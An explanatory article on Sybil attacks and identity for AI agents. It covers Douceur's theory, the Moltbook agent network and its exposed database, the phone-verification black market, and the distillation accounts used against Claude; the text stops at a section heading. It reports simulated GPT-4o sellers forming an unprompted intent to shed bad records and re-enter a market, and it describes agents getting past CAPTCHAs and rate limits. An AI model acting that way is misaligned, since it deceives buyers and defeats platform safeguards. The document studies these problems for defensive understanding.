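# Identity and Sybil resistance among AI agents

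## What goes wrong when identities are free

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as posting, buying or calling other online services. Its principal is the person or organisation that controls it and for whom it acts. Its operator is the party that runs the software, who may or may not be the principal. Other systems usually can't identify either party and deal only with an identity, which is whatever a given system treats as one participant, such as an account, a cryptographic key, a wallet address or an entry in a registry. Votes, star ratings, free trials and bans all depend on the assumption that one identity roughly means one principal. In a Sybil attack, one principal exploits that assumption by using many identities to gain influence or benefits meant for many separate parties. Sybil resistance is the effort to prevent such attacks,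 or at least make them harder.

If a service gives each account 100 free requests a month, one operator can register 1,000 agents, each with its own account and key, and collect 100,000 free requests. The service's logs are accurate, every signature is valid, and no account exceeds its allowance. Authentication proves that a message comes from the holder of a given identity. It can't prevent this abuse, because a valid signature doesn't show how many other identities the signer holds.

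The service has failed at three separate tasks, and fixing one may not fix the others. The first is counting how many parties are behind the accounts. The service counts 1,000 when there is only one, and if the agents were voting on a proposal or rating a seller, that error would be the only harm. The second is limiting how much each party can take, which a service can do without counting anybody. If opening an account cost more than 100 requests are worth, the operator would gain nothing from a second account. The service wouldn't need to learn who owned which account, although it would no longer be giving much away.

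Accountability is the ability to trace an agent's act to a principal and penalize that principal for it. If one of the operator's 1,000 agents sends spam and the service bans it, the operator loses a thousandth of the fleet and can register a replacement the same minute. Whitewashing is dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again with a fresh one. An operator who never ran two agents at once could do this every week, so even a perfect daily count of parties would not stop it.

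Security engineers sometimes group these problems with impersonation. For example, the threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classifies two attacks as spoofing: an impostor presenting another agent's credentials, and a "Sybil swarm" of identities that are each valid. Signatures stop the impostor but not the swarm, because the swarm uses no false credentials.

### Douceur's argument

The term and the central result come from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 Microsoft Research paper on peer-to-peer networks. These networks keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it. If those machines are really one hostile machine under several names, it can destroy every copy.

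In Douceur's model, participants know one another only through messages on a shared medium. An identity is anything that persists from one message to the next, such as the fingerprint of a cryptographic key. Nobody else can forge that fingerprint, but anyone can create a new one by generating another key. The other assumptions favor the defender: messages always arrive, nobody can flood the network, and nobody can break the encryption. Because the result is negative, these assumptions make it stronger.

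Without a trusted authority, a participant must either test newcomers directly or rely on members it has already accepted to vouch for them. A direct test can show that two identities belong to different parties only if together they complete a task that one party could not do alone. The test therefore has to use up a resource, such as bandwidth, storage or computing power. A typical test gives the newcomer a random number and asks for a string that, when combined with that number and run through a hash function, produces a result ending in *n* zeros. The newcomer can only guess, and each extra zero doubles the work, but checking an answer takes one step.

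The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass any test for getting an identity. If that participant has resources *r*, the test can demand at most *r*, so an attacker with *k* times *r* can pass it *k* times under *k* names. For example, if a network admits old phones and an attacker rents a server 500 times as powerful as one of them, the attacker gets 500 identities, even if most members own good desktop computers. A harder puzzle would reduce that number but shut out the phones.

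The limit of *k* identities holds only if all the tests happen at the same time. If newcomers take the test one after another, an attacker can solve one puzzle, then use the same machine to solve the next under a new name, and repeat this indefinitely. Any website that lets people sign up when they like has this problem. Storage tests are a partial exception because the tester can keep demanding excerpts of the stored data, but this also fills honest members' disks with test data.

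A system that admits anyone vouched for by *q* existing members is still vulnerable. Attackers who hold *q* accepted names, whether as *q* conspirators or as one sufficiently powerful machine, can vouch for any number of fictitious members. Later proofs about reputation functions made this weakness more exact. If honest members also run their tests at different times, an attacker with minimal equipment can show a different name to each group of *q* testers and collect enough vouchers for every name. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, the attacker can gain 100 identities.

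For resource tests to work, all participants need nearly equal resources, all of them must test all identities at once, and the number of vouchers must exceed the number of hostile participants in the whole system. Douceur thought no large network could justify these assumptions or meet them in practice.

Douceur's result assumes that there is no trusted authority. An authority could avoid the problem by giving every party exactly one certificate. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring uniqueness, the property that each principal has only one identity, or that a system can count all of a principal's identities as one. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person and keep track of lost and stolen certificates.

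Many systems implicitly rely on an authority. A network that tells its members apart by internet address depends on ICANN, the body that coordinates those addresses, and Douceur warned that an unrelated change to the address system could remove the protection. Phone numbers and credit cards work similarly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that they are useful checks on duplicate accounts because getting one usually involves an identity check.

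### The price of a fresh start

Douceur's attacker holds many names at once. A year earlier, *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) had analyzed what happens when people can take new names one after another.

Their model is a repeated game. In each round the players meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can look up the past conduct of every name, but nobody can tell a true newcomer from an old player with a new name.

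With permanent names, players can easily sustain cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. Cheating then gains a player 1 today but loses 2 tomorrow, so it isn't worthwhile for anyone likely to stay in the game. With free names, a cheater can keep the gain, take a new name, and meet a partner who cooperates because that name has no record of cheating. Collective punishment, where everybody cheats forever once anyone does, would solve this in theory, but a single typing mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation, and in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

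Friedman and Resnick call the convention that survives "paying your dues." When a veteran with a clean record meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, and the veteran cheats in somewhat more than half of all rounds. A player who takes a new name now loses about as much as one act of cheating gains, so veterans keep their names. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who turn over each round. If a tenth of them do, the average is about 0.95.

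The five per cent loss falls almost entirely on real newcomers who have done nothing wrong, because the dues deter veterans from changing names. Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other stable convention does noticeably better in a large population where mistakes happen. Veterans must on average expect to do better than newcomers, by enough that nobody gains from cheating and returning under a new name. Moving value from newcomers to veterans creates that gap with the least waste. The distrust a new seller meets on an auction site is therefore hard to dismiss as mere prejudice, because where names are free, some such distrust keeps the old sellers honest.

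An entry fee works badly as a deterrent to cheating when players differ in wealth. In one of the paper's examples, a unit of money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones. Cheating gains a player 1 unit of payoff, so a fee large enough to deter the rich takes more than 100 units from a poor player, who can expect only about 10 from their entire time in the game. The poor therefore stay away. A fee low enough for them to join would not stop the rich from cheating.

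Friedman and Resnick preferred what they called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person one pseudonym per community, using a cryptographic signature that keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym went to whom. This restores full cooperation without anyone having to reveal a real name. Ford and Strauss, at MIT, argued that accountability online usually fails because identities are disposable, though anonymity gets the blame. The scheme still needs someone who can tell people apart, and it weakens if people let others use their identities. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), an essay by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, says a system can have only two of three properties, being decentralised, anonymous or accountable, and the lifetime pseudonym gives up decentralisation.

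In this game every encounter has the same stakes, whereas a good reputation normally brings in bigger jobs. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, include this effect in a model of AI agents selling services. An agent handles an amount of money *v*, of which it could steal a share θ or earn a share *f* as its honest fee. If it steals, it forfeits a deposit equal to a share *s* of *v*, and coming back afterwards costs *r*. Leaving aside running costs and future income, cheating pays more than honesty when (θ − *f* − *s*) × *v* is greater than *r*. For example, an agent that handles $10,000, could steal half, earns 5% and has posted no deposit would make $4,500 more by cheating, before the cost of coming back. If that cost is close to zero, only the prospect of future income restrains whoever controls the agent. A better reputation raises that income, but it also raises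 *v*, and with it the amount the agent could steal.

### What changes when the participants are agents

Both older results allow for names that are easy to create, but running many names convincingly used to require people to write the reviews and keep the personas apart. An agent does that work itself, and copying it costs almost nothing. This weakens the defences in *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents edit together. New identities start with a minimal voting weight, so *m* fake ones add at most about *m* times that minimum. The bound is correct, but *m* can run into the thousands. The protocol also makes newcomers wait before they gain influence, which the paper rates as a weak barrier against a patient attacker, and a thousand identities can all wait at the same time. Dues such as this waiting period deter an attacker with many identities only if each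 identity must separately give up something scarce.

There is some evidence that agents discover whitewashing without help. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and past ratings. Probes of the sellers' reasoning before they acted found an intent to shed a bad record and re-enter the market in 63.4% of cases, though nobody had told them to. When sellers could back a claim with a deposit that they lost if a buyer proved it false, sales of misdescribed goods fell from about 46 per run to 14. The evidence is thin (five runs, one ageing model, and mostly stated intentions), but the results are in the direction the theory predicts.

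With agents, an operator can also do the reverse and keep a good name while changing what it refers to. Older reputation systems assume that a name keeps referring to roughly the same participant. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that these systems don't account for an operator replacing an agent's code, after which a long clean record may describe software that no longer runs.

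AI models can now pass some of the tests designed to keep software out. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 people with three AI models on the same browser tasks. On two kinds of CAPTCHA, the familiar picture puzzles, people's and models' scores were statistically indistinguishable, though they clicked differently. Across 13 tasks where scores matched, a classifier that looked at behaviour during the task separated people from agents with an average accuracy measure of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model trained on millions of human decisions passed as human in 44% of its runs on three of the tasks, so an attacker can train a model to reduce the remaining differences. (Three of the paper's four authors work for a company called Proof of Human.) Some puzzles are harder for models. In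 *HLL* (2026), a benchmark of ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved every instance of five kinds on cluttered web pages, but only 22% of the kind it did worst on.

Better puzzles would not help much, because they separate humans from bots, which is the wrong distinction. Bots make about 57% of web requests, according to Cloudflare figures in The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*, and many of them do what their owners could legitimately do by hand. Cloudflare gives the example of an assistant that books concert tickets for its user, and notes that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". A person who solves one puzzle can also solve another to open a second account.

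A system also can't simply allow one agent per person. Reid and colleagues describe an ordinary organisation that uses several agents in a claims-processing pipeline, and someone might reasonably keep one agent for email and another for shopping. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind 1.5 million agents, but even that ratio does not prove abuse by itself. A workable rule has to apply to principals. Reid and colleagues therefore pair a limit of one root credential per person with a visible link from each agent to its principal, so that 1,000 endorsements from one owner can count as one.

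### Four families of defence

Proof of personhood is a check that an identity belongs to a real human who has no other identity in the same system. It drops Douceur's premise that participants interact only through messages and differ only in how much equipment they own, and it usually needs an authority or a physical meeting. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings at which each attendee gets one online persona. Because a person can attend only one party at a time, holding the parties at the same hour would also satisfy the requirement for simultaneous tests.

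A registry is a list that gives each agent an identifier and records facts about it, such as its owner, address or ratings. If whoever keeps the list checks for duplicate principals, the registry is the trusted authority that Douceur's model leaves out. A registry that anyone can join repeatedly relaxes none of his assumptions, because names in his model are already lasting and hard to forge.

Stake is money that participants lock up as a condition of taking part or as the measure of their influence. A system can take some of it as a penalty, which is known as slashing. Where influence follows the money, *k* times the resources still buys *k* times the influence, but an attacker gains nothing by hiding this behind many names, because a deposit split across 1,000 names carries the same weight as it would under one. Money locked under one name cannot be locked under another at the same time,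 so the attacker cannot reuse it across names as they could a puzzle-solving machine. The drawback is that the system no longer counts parties, and a rich principal openly outweighs many poor ones.

Binding to an owner ties each agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. This also requires a trusted authority, often the state that issued the owner's identity documents. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), for example, would require checking the legal entity behind an agent before the agent could have an identity. The owner may then run as many agents as it likes, but it can be banned or sued, and it can't escape the ban or lawsuit by giving an agent a new name.

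## Moltbook: a social network with no check on registration

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that works much like Reddit. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026 and has said that AI wrote all of its code. Agents post and comment in topic forums called submolts and vote on one another's posts and comments, and the votes count toward a score called karma. Humans may watch but are officially barred from taking part. Many of the first members ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on its owner's computer. Within days the press was reporting that the agents had started a religion, and the site was advertising 1.5 million agents.

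To register an agent, its owner told it to read and follow an instruction file on Moltbook's website, according to The Daily Wire. The agent received an API key, a secret string that identified its account in each later request. The owner could then claim the agent by posting a set message on X, formerly Twitter. The message began "I'm claiming my AI agent" and gave the agent's name, according to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a study that compared agents with their owners. Agents could be on the site without being claimed. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which mapped the site's first 30 days, found agents that nobody had claimed.

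The message on X shows that whoever controls the agent also controls an X account, but not that this person has only one. Moltbook did not set a per-person limit of the kind proof of personhood makes possible. It also lacked more basic checks. Wiz, a cloud security company, examined the site at the end of January. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, explains that a simple script could register millions of agents, one request each, because nothing limited how fast anyone could sign up. A person could also post as an "agent" by sending the site an ordinary web request, and Moltbook could not tell the difference.

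By late February an agent had to solve a CAPTCHA before posting. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) analysed 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days and noted that a person, or a script that calls a language model, could also solve the puzzle. Its data include two spam campaigns that at their peak produced about 5,000 posts in one minute. At some point Moltbook limited its API to roughly 100 requests a minute, which affected data collection for *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). If that limit applies to each key, a spammer could get round it by using more keys, which were free.

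### What the exposed database held

Wiz researchers got the figure of 17,000 human owners from Moltbook's database. They found the database's address and a key to it in the JavaScript that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Supabase, which hosts the database, expects such keys to be public, provided that the developer turns on rules limiting which rows each visitor can see. Moltbook's developer hadn't, so anyone with the key could read and change every table.

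One table listed about 1.5 million agents with their API keys. Another listed just over 17,000 owners with their email addresses and X handles, which works out to about 88 agents per owner. Wiz contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January, and the last security hole was closed about three hours later.

Until then, Moltbook couldn't even reliably authenticate its agents. Their keys were publicly accessible, so a stranger could post as any agent on the site, including those with the most karma, and could rewrite existing posts. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people used such security flaws to stage one of the site's most famous posts, in which an agent seemed to urge others to invent a language that humans couldn't read.

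### Eighty-eight agents per owner, or one

The ratio of 88 is an average over every registration, and one man may account for much of it. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani 2026, Associated Press) reports that Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, said he had directed his own agent to register 1 million users. The Daily Wire attributes about 500,000 of the 1.5 million registrations to him. Without those 500,000, the ratio falls from 88 to 59. If the full 1 million were already in the database when Wiz counted, excluding them lowers it to 29. Wiz's report gives the ratio without mentioning these registrations.

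An average like this is also a poor measure of how many agents a typical owner has. Suppose 100 people each register one agent, and one of them then runs a script that adds 8,700 more. The site now has an average of 88 agents per owner, although 99 of the 100 owners have only one. The calculation also depends on every agent having an owner in the other table. If a script creates agents that nobody claims, they raise the average because they add to the number of agents without adding any owners.

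Mukherjee and colleagues got a very different result because their crawler found agents through the site's feeds and so missed most accounts that had never done anything. It collected 11,874 agents and 9,019 X handles. Schlicht's handle had 2,328 agents, the next had 4, and only six handles in the sample had more than one agent. Excluding Schlicht's, there were about 1.06 agents per handle.

Both results can be right, because most registered agents never posted or commented. By 2 February, 20,894 agents had published a post, according to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*. That is 1.4% of the number in Wiz's database. The paper's explanation is that many owners signed up but never started their agent, though bulk registration by script would have had the same effect. The gap remained in later months. A homepage screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (February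 2026) shows a counter above 2.8 million agents. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, combined three large collections of the site's content and found 181,585 agents that had posted or commented by mid-June.

Schlicht's 2,328 agents are harder to explain. Mukherjee and colleagues say that he created many agents to maintain and test the site. But his handle is also in the owner field for all ten agents they list as having drawn the most discussion. One of these wrote a widely read warning about malicious instruction files, which would be odd for a test account. Schlicht may have run most of Moltbook's best-known agents, or the owner field may be wrong for many agents, for instance because the site filled in the founder's handle where it had no other. The published data don't settle which explanation is right, and I would not rely much on the number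 either way.

Neither count measures the number of principals. Wiz counted registrations, and Mukherjee and colleagues counted X handles attached to visible agents, so one operator with 50 X accounts would look like 50 owners in both. Agent names suggest that some operators did have multiple accounts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) grouped agents whose names differed only by a number or a common ending such as "bot", and found that 6,823 of 22,020 early agents (31%) belonged to groups of three or more. The largest group was 167 agents called some version of "coalition_node". Names are weak evidence, since unrelated people might choose the same one, such as "Gpt", the base name of 125 agents. On a blockchain, shared funding can also be a sign of common control, but free accounts leave no funding to trace.

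### Telling people from agents by their timing

Li mainly asked which agents were acting by themselves and which were posting because a person had just told them to. This mattered at the time because of the headlines about machine religion and machine consciousness.

The method relies on OpenClaw's heartbeat feature, which activates an agent at regular intervals. Moltbook's instruction file set the interval at four hours or more. At each heartbeat, the agent checks the site, decides whether to post, and then stays inactive until the next one. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, which should become less even if a person prompts it at irregular times.

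Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Dividing by the average lets an agent that posts hourly be compared with one that posts daily. Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy, one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and anything in between as mixed.

Take two invented agents that each make five posts in 16 hours. Each has four gaps, with an average of 4 hours.

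- The first agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. They differ from the average by 0, 0, 1 and −1, so the mean squared difference is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The coefficient is 0.71 / 4, or 0.18, and the agent counts as autonomous.
- The second agent's gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The differences are −3, −3, −3 and 9, the mean squared difference is 27, and the standard deviation is about 5.2. The coefficient is 1.3, and the agent counts as human-influenced.

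Li collected posts from the site's first fourteen days and calculated the coefficient for every agent with at least five posts. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the data (18%) had posted often enough to classify.

One problem with this reasoning is that agents on a heartbeat choose whether to post, so an agent that often chooses not to will look irregular even without human involvement. For example, an agent might wake every four hours, post four times in a row, then stay quiet for six wakings before posting again. Its gaps are 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours, which give a coefficient of 1.04 and count as human-influenced. More generally, if an agent posts at each waking with probability *p*, its coefficient tends towards √(1 − *p*), so it has to post on more than three quarters of its wakings to get below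 0.5. A person can also put prompts on a timer, as Li acknowledges, which can make a human-prompted agent look autonomous.

### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of agents known to be autonomous or human-run, so Li used an outage to check the method instead. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. It had reset every agent's credentials by the time it came back on 3 February, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that agents under close human direction would return first. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

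Several faults weaken this comparison as evidence. The 36.9% does not match Li's figure of 54.8% for the whole period, which would shrink the difference from 51 percentage points to 33. Li also writes elsewhere in the paper that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before the human operators did, and reports that 47.9% of agents looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February. The outage dates are also unreliable. One pair of times in the paper makes the outage 68 hours long, and the data contain comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly down.

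More seriously, the outage may have created some of the irregularity. Li describes dropping gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention dropping the shutdown. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for all fourteen days except during the outage would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. Its coefficient of variation would be about 1.02, so the method would classify it as human-influenced. Agents that were active before the breach and came straight back would have such a gap in their records, so agents labelled human-influenced could dominate the first six hours whoever was controlling them.

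Li also checked whether agents with irregular timing were more likely to post advertising or to announce that they had completed a task, and whether their owners' X accounts looked different. Neither signal had a detectable association with timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both. Li interprets this to mean that the signals capture separate kinds of human involvement. That may be right, but one would also expect this result if the timing measure, or the others, didn't capture human involvement very well.

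Li also traced six of the site's viral themes to the first agent that posted about each, and none of these agents was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was mixed, and two could not be classified from their posting history. The result is suggestive, but it rests on the four accounts that could be classified. Li completed the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain. The safest conclusion is that many of Moltbook's busier agents did not post at regular intervals, but it is still unknown how many were controlled by a person.

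### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Comparing several accounts can sometimes show how many an operator has, which the timing of one account can't. Li noticed that four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) had written 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, or 131,399 of 405,707. At least two of them had commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. Nearly all of their comments with a readable date were from 5 February.

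Li concludes that one person ran all four. The 12-second gap is good evidence of a shared script. The comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents, which Li admits counts against a single operator, but this is weak evidence because a language model can produce varied text on request. The small number of identities is more striking, since EnronEnjoyer alone wrote 11% of the comments. An attacker needs many identities to win a vote or get round a limit on each account, but one is enough to flood a site that has no effective limit.

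Afterwards the four accounts' share fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. Li attributes this to "platform intervention" in the abstract, but the body of the paper reports only that the accounts stopped. They would also have stopped if their operator had lost interest. Li's collection method changed at the same time, which may explain some of the fall. Up to 5 February it aimed to collect every comment, and from then on it favoured posts with many comments, whereas the four accounts had nearly always commented on posts with few upvotes. New high-volume accounts soon appeared, including one that posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours, but it is unknown whether they belonged to the same operator. Even if Moltbook did ban the four accounts, nothing prevented their operator from returning under new identities, a practice known as whitewashing.

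Mukherjee and colleagues looked for coordination across the whole site, which they defined as at least five agents commenting or voting on the same post within ten minutes. They found 5,479 episodes. Posts with an episode appeared in the site's feeds about 3.4 times as often as similar posts from the same submolt and period, or about twice as often when the researchers left out accounts linked to the site's own operation. This gives only a rough idea of what a Sybil attacker could gain on Moltbook. Good posts attract both crowds and prominence, and when thousands of agents read the same feed, five with different owners can easily turn up within ten minutes. The researchers warn against treating coordination as proof of bad intent.

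### A registry "tethered to human owners"

On 10 March 2026, Meta said it was buying Moltbook. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division. Meta's Vishal Shah explained the deal's appeal in an internal post quoted by The Decoder, writing that Moltbook's team had established "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners."

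At the time, Moltbook linked an agent to its owner through a message on X, so the link was only as reliable as the owner's X account. Li examined 18,651 accounts that owned agents and found that 30.9% had no followers. Another 6.7% had handles made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic sign-ups. Some of the accounts without followers surely belonged to real people who opened one just to claim an agent. But banning such an owner only takes away an account they never used for anything else, and a victim who wants to know who was responsible will find only an empty profile.

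Moltbook did not require every agent to have an owner, or check whether one person used several handles. Recording an owner for each agent is still a sound idea, and the rule that Reid and colleagues propose depends on it.

When Meta bought Moltbook, it said existing users could stay on temporarily. The site was still busy in mid-June, when Lai and colleagues last collected data, and they could find and contact owners through the X accounts on agents' profiles. It is unclear whether Meta has since added any check on who holds those accounts or on how many agents one person can claim.

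## Bought accounts: phone verification and the 24,000 accounts at Anthropic

X, which Moltbook relied on to identify agents' owners, can ask new users for a phone number, as most large platforms can. The platform texts a one-time code to that number, and the user types it in. A correct code shows that the user can read messages sent to that number at that moment, but the user may have other numbers and may not keep this one.

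The phone check has one advantage over the entry fees that Friedman and Resnick analysed, which kept poor newcomers out. Most honest people already own a phone, so their first account costs them nothing extra, while someone who wants 1,000 accounts needs many more numbers. How well the check works therefore depends on the market price of extra numbers, which can now be bought.

### The trade in phone numbers

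Some vendors start with ordinary SIM cards. Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network* describes suspects who allegedly travelled around Europe buying large quantities of cards from different mobile operators. Vendors put the cards into SIM boxes, devices that each use hundreds of cards at once, according to The Record's *European police bust network selling thousands of phone numbers to scammers* (2025). Other vendors get virtual numbers from companies that supply them to businesses by the thousand. Virtual numbers are cheaper, but they often carry data showing where they came from, and many platforms now reject them.

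A phone verification can cost much less than the SIM card behind it because the vendor can reuse the number. A customer usually rents the number just long enough to receive one code, and the vendor can then rent it to somebody signing up for a different platform. If a SIM card costs $5 and the vendor sells one code on each of 100 platforms, an average price of 5 cents per code covers the card.

Further along the chain, resellers sell finished accounts, so the buyer never faces the phone check. Small resellers broker existing accounts or create them by hand, while the largest take bulk orders and have customer support.

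A mobile operator may see more than a platform, which sees only a series of valid numbers. The Vilnius investigation began when police noticed unusually heavy use of prepaid cards around certain phone masts. They still had trouble finding the boxes, which were inside large commercial buildings.

### What a verification costs

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks prices in this market. Its researchers published an analysis of a year of data in *Science* in December 2025. They identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. The index uses data from four of these at a time, with the others in reserve, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

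A script collects each vendor's price and stock for every combination of platform and country. When the index opened in July 2024, it covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and territories, according to COTSI's *Methodology*. The platforms include social networks, banks, crypto exchanges and OpenAI. The index weights average prices by stock, so if one vendor has 900 verifications at 10 cents and another has 100 at $1, the average is 19 cents, not 55. The index records asking prices, so it can't show how many verifications anyone bought.

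Between July 2024 and July 2025, a phone verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Worldwide averages by platform were $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial."

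The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. That is plausible, though countries differ in many other ways. They have more specific evidence on elections. Across eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections, they found that prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but they found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an account meant to look local needs a local number, whereas most readers wouldn't notice that a Facebook account commenting on an American election was registered in Russia.

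If a platform accepts numbers from any country and doesn't show users where they come from, an attacker can buy British numbers for 10 cents instead of Japanese ones for $4.93. The platform's security therefore depends on the lowest price among the countries it accepts. Japan's high price protects a service only if the service requires Japanese numbers, or if users can see where an account was registered and care about it.

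Listed prices can also understate the cost of an account that works. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. They attributed much of the gap to whether the vendor used virtual or physical SIMs. At 21%, a buyer needs nearly five attempts per account on average, and a platform may block the buyer's internet address after a failure. A high price for WhatsApp verification may also reflect strong demand as well as good defences.

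Laws have affected the supply of phone verifications in some countries. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications using Russian numbers, though those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain passed Europe's first law against SIM farms in April 2025, but the published study ended too soon to show much about its effect.

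### SIMCARTEL

On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia raided a business they suspected of renting out phone numbers in bulk. The State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* lists 1,200 SIM boxes, 40,000 SIM cards and five servers among the items seized. The service offered numbers from more than 80 countries and could be used to register on more than 160 online services. Investigators estimate that customers used it to create about 50 million accounts. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) gives the same device and card counts and "close to 50 million" accounts, while CyberScoop quotes a figure of more than 49 million from Europol, the EU's police agency.

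The 50 million accounts work out to 1,250 for each of the 40,000 cards, which is more than one card should allow. If each number could open one account on each of 160 services, 40,000 cards would yield 6.4 million accounts, and 50 million accounts would take at least 312,500 numbers. The business must have replaced its cards many times, or the services let people reuse numbers, or both. Either way, the seized cards were probably only the stock in use on the day of the raid.

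Police linked the service to about 3,200 victims in Latvia and Austria, who lost nearly €5 million. Some had received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as their son or daughter, who claimed to have a new number and an urgent bill. The known losses average about 10 euro cents per account. Police probably haven't found every victim, and many accounts may have served other purposes. But a business like this can evidently survive even if most of its accounts earn their users very little.

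The case also shows that a phone number does little for accountability. A platform that traced a fraudulent account to its number would have reached a SIM card in a box in Latvia. The Record describes the numbers as registered to people in more than 80 countries, but other people were using them.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

AI companies have the same problem with accounts, and more to lose from it. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, accused three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their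 own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from using it on Claude, and the company doesn't sell access in China.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, or 22 a day if spread over a month. An ordinary customer could easily reach that, so a per-account limit loose enough for real customers would have let the average fraudulent account through.

The number of exchanges per account differed widely among the laboratories, though. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said that Moonshot had used "hundreds" of accounts, so each averaged at least 3,400 exchanges. The other two laboratories would then have averaged fewer than 600 per account. If Anthropic had capped every account at 1,000 exchanges in total, Moonshot would have needed 3,400 accounts instead of hundreds. Verifying them at the American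 price of 26 cents each would have cost $884.

Anthropic named education, security research and startup accounts as the most commonly exploited routes, and has since tightened verification for all three. It did not say that anyone had got past phone verification. Anthropic also described commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

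Phone numbers are nevertheless part of this trade. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises a profile of the market that Zilan Qian wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Some suppliers register Claude accounts in bulk, while others provide foreign phone numbers or ways to pay. Where a service demands identity documents, intermediaries forge them. If that fails, human agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the check in person.

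Resellers make the number of accounts a poor measure of the number of laboratories. One laboratory may be behind thousands of accounts, and resellers divide single subscriptions among several customers. They also sell logs of their customers' conversations to model makers, so a laboratory can get Claude's answers without opening an account.

### How Anthropic linked the accounts

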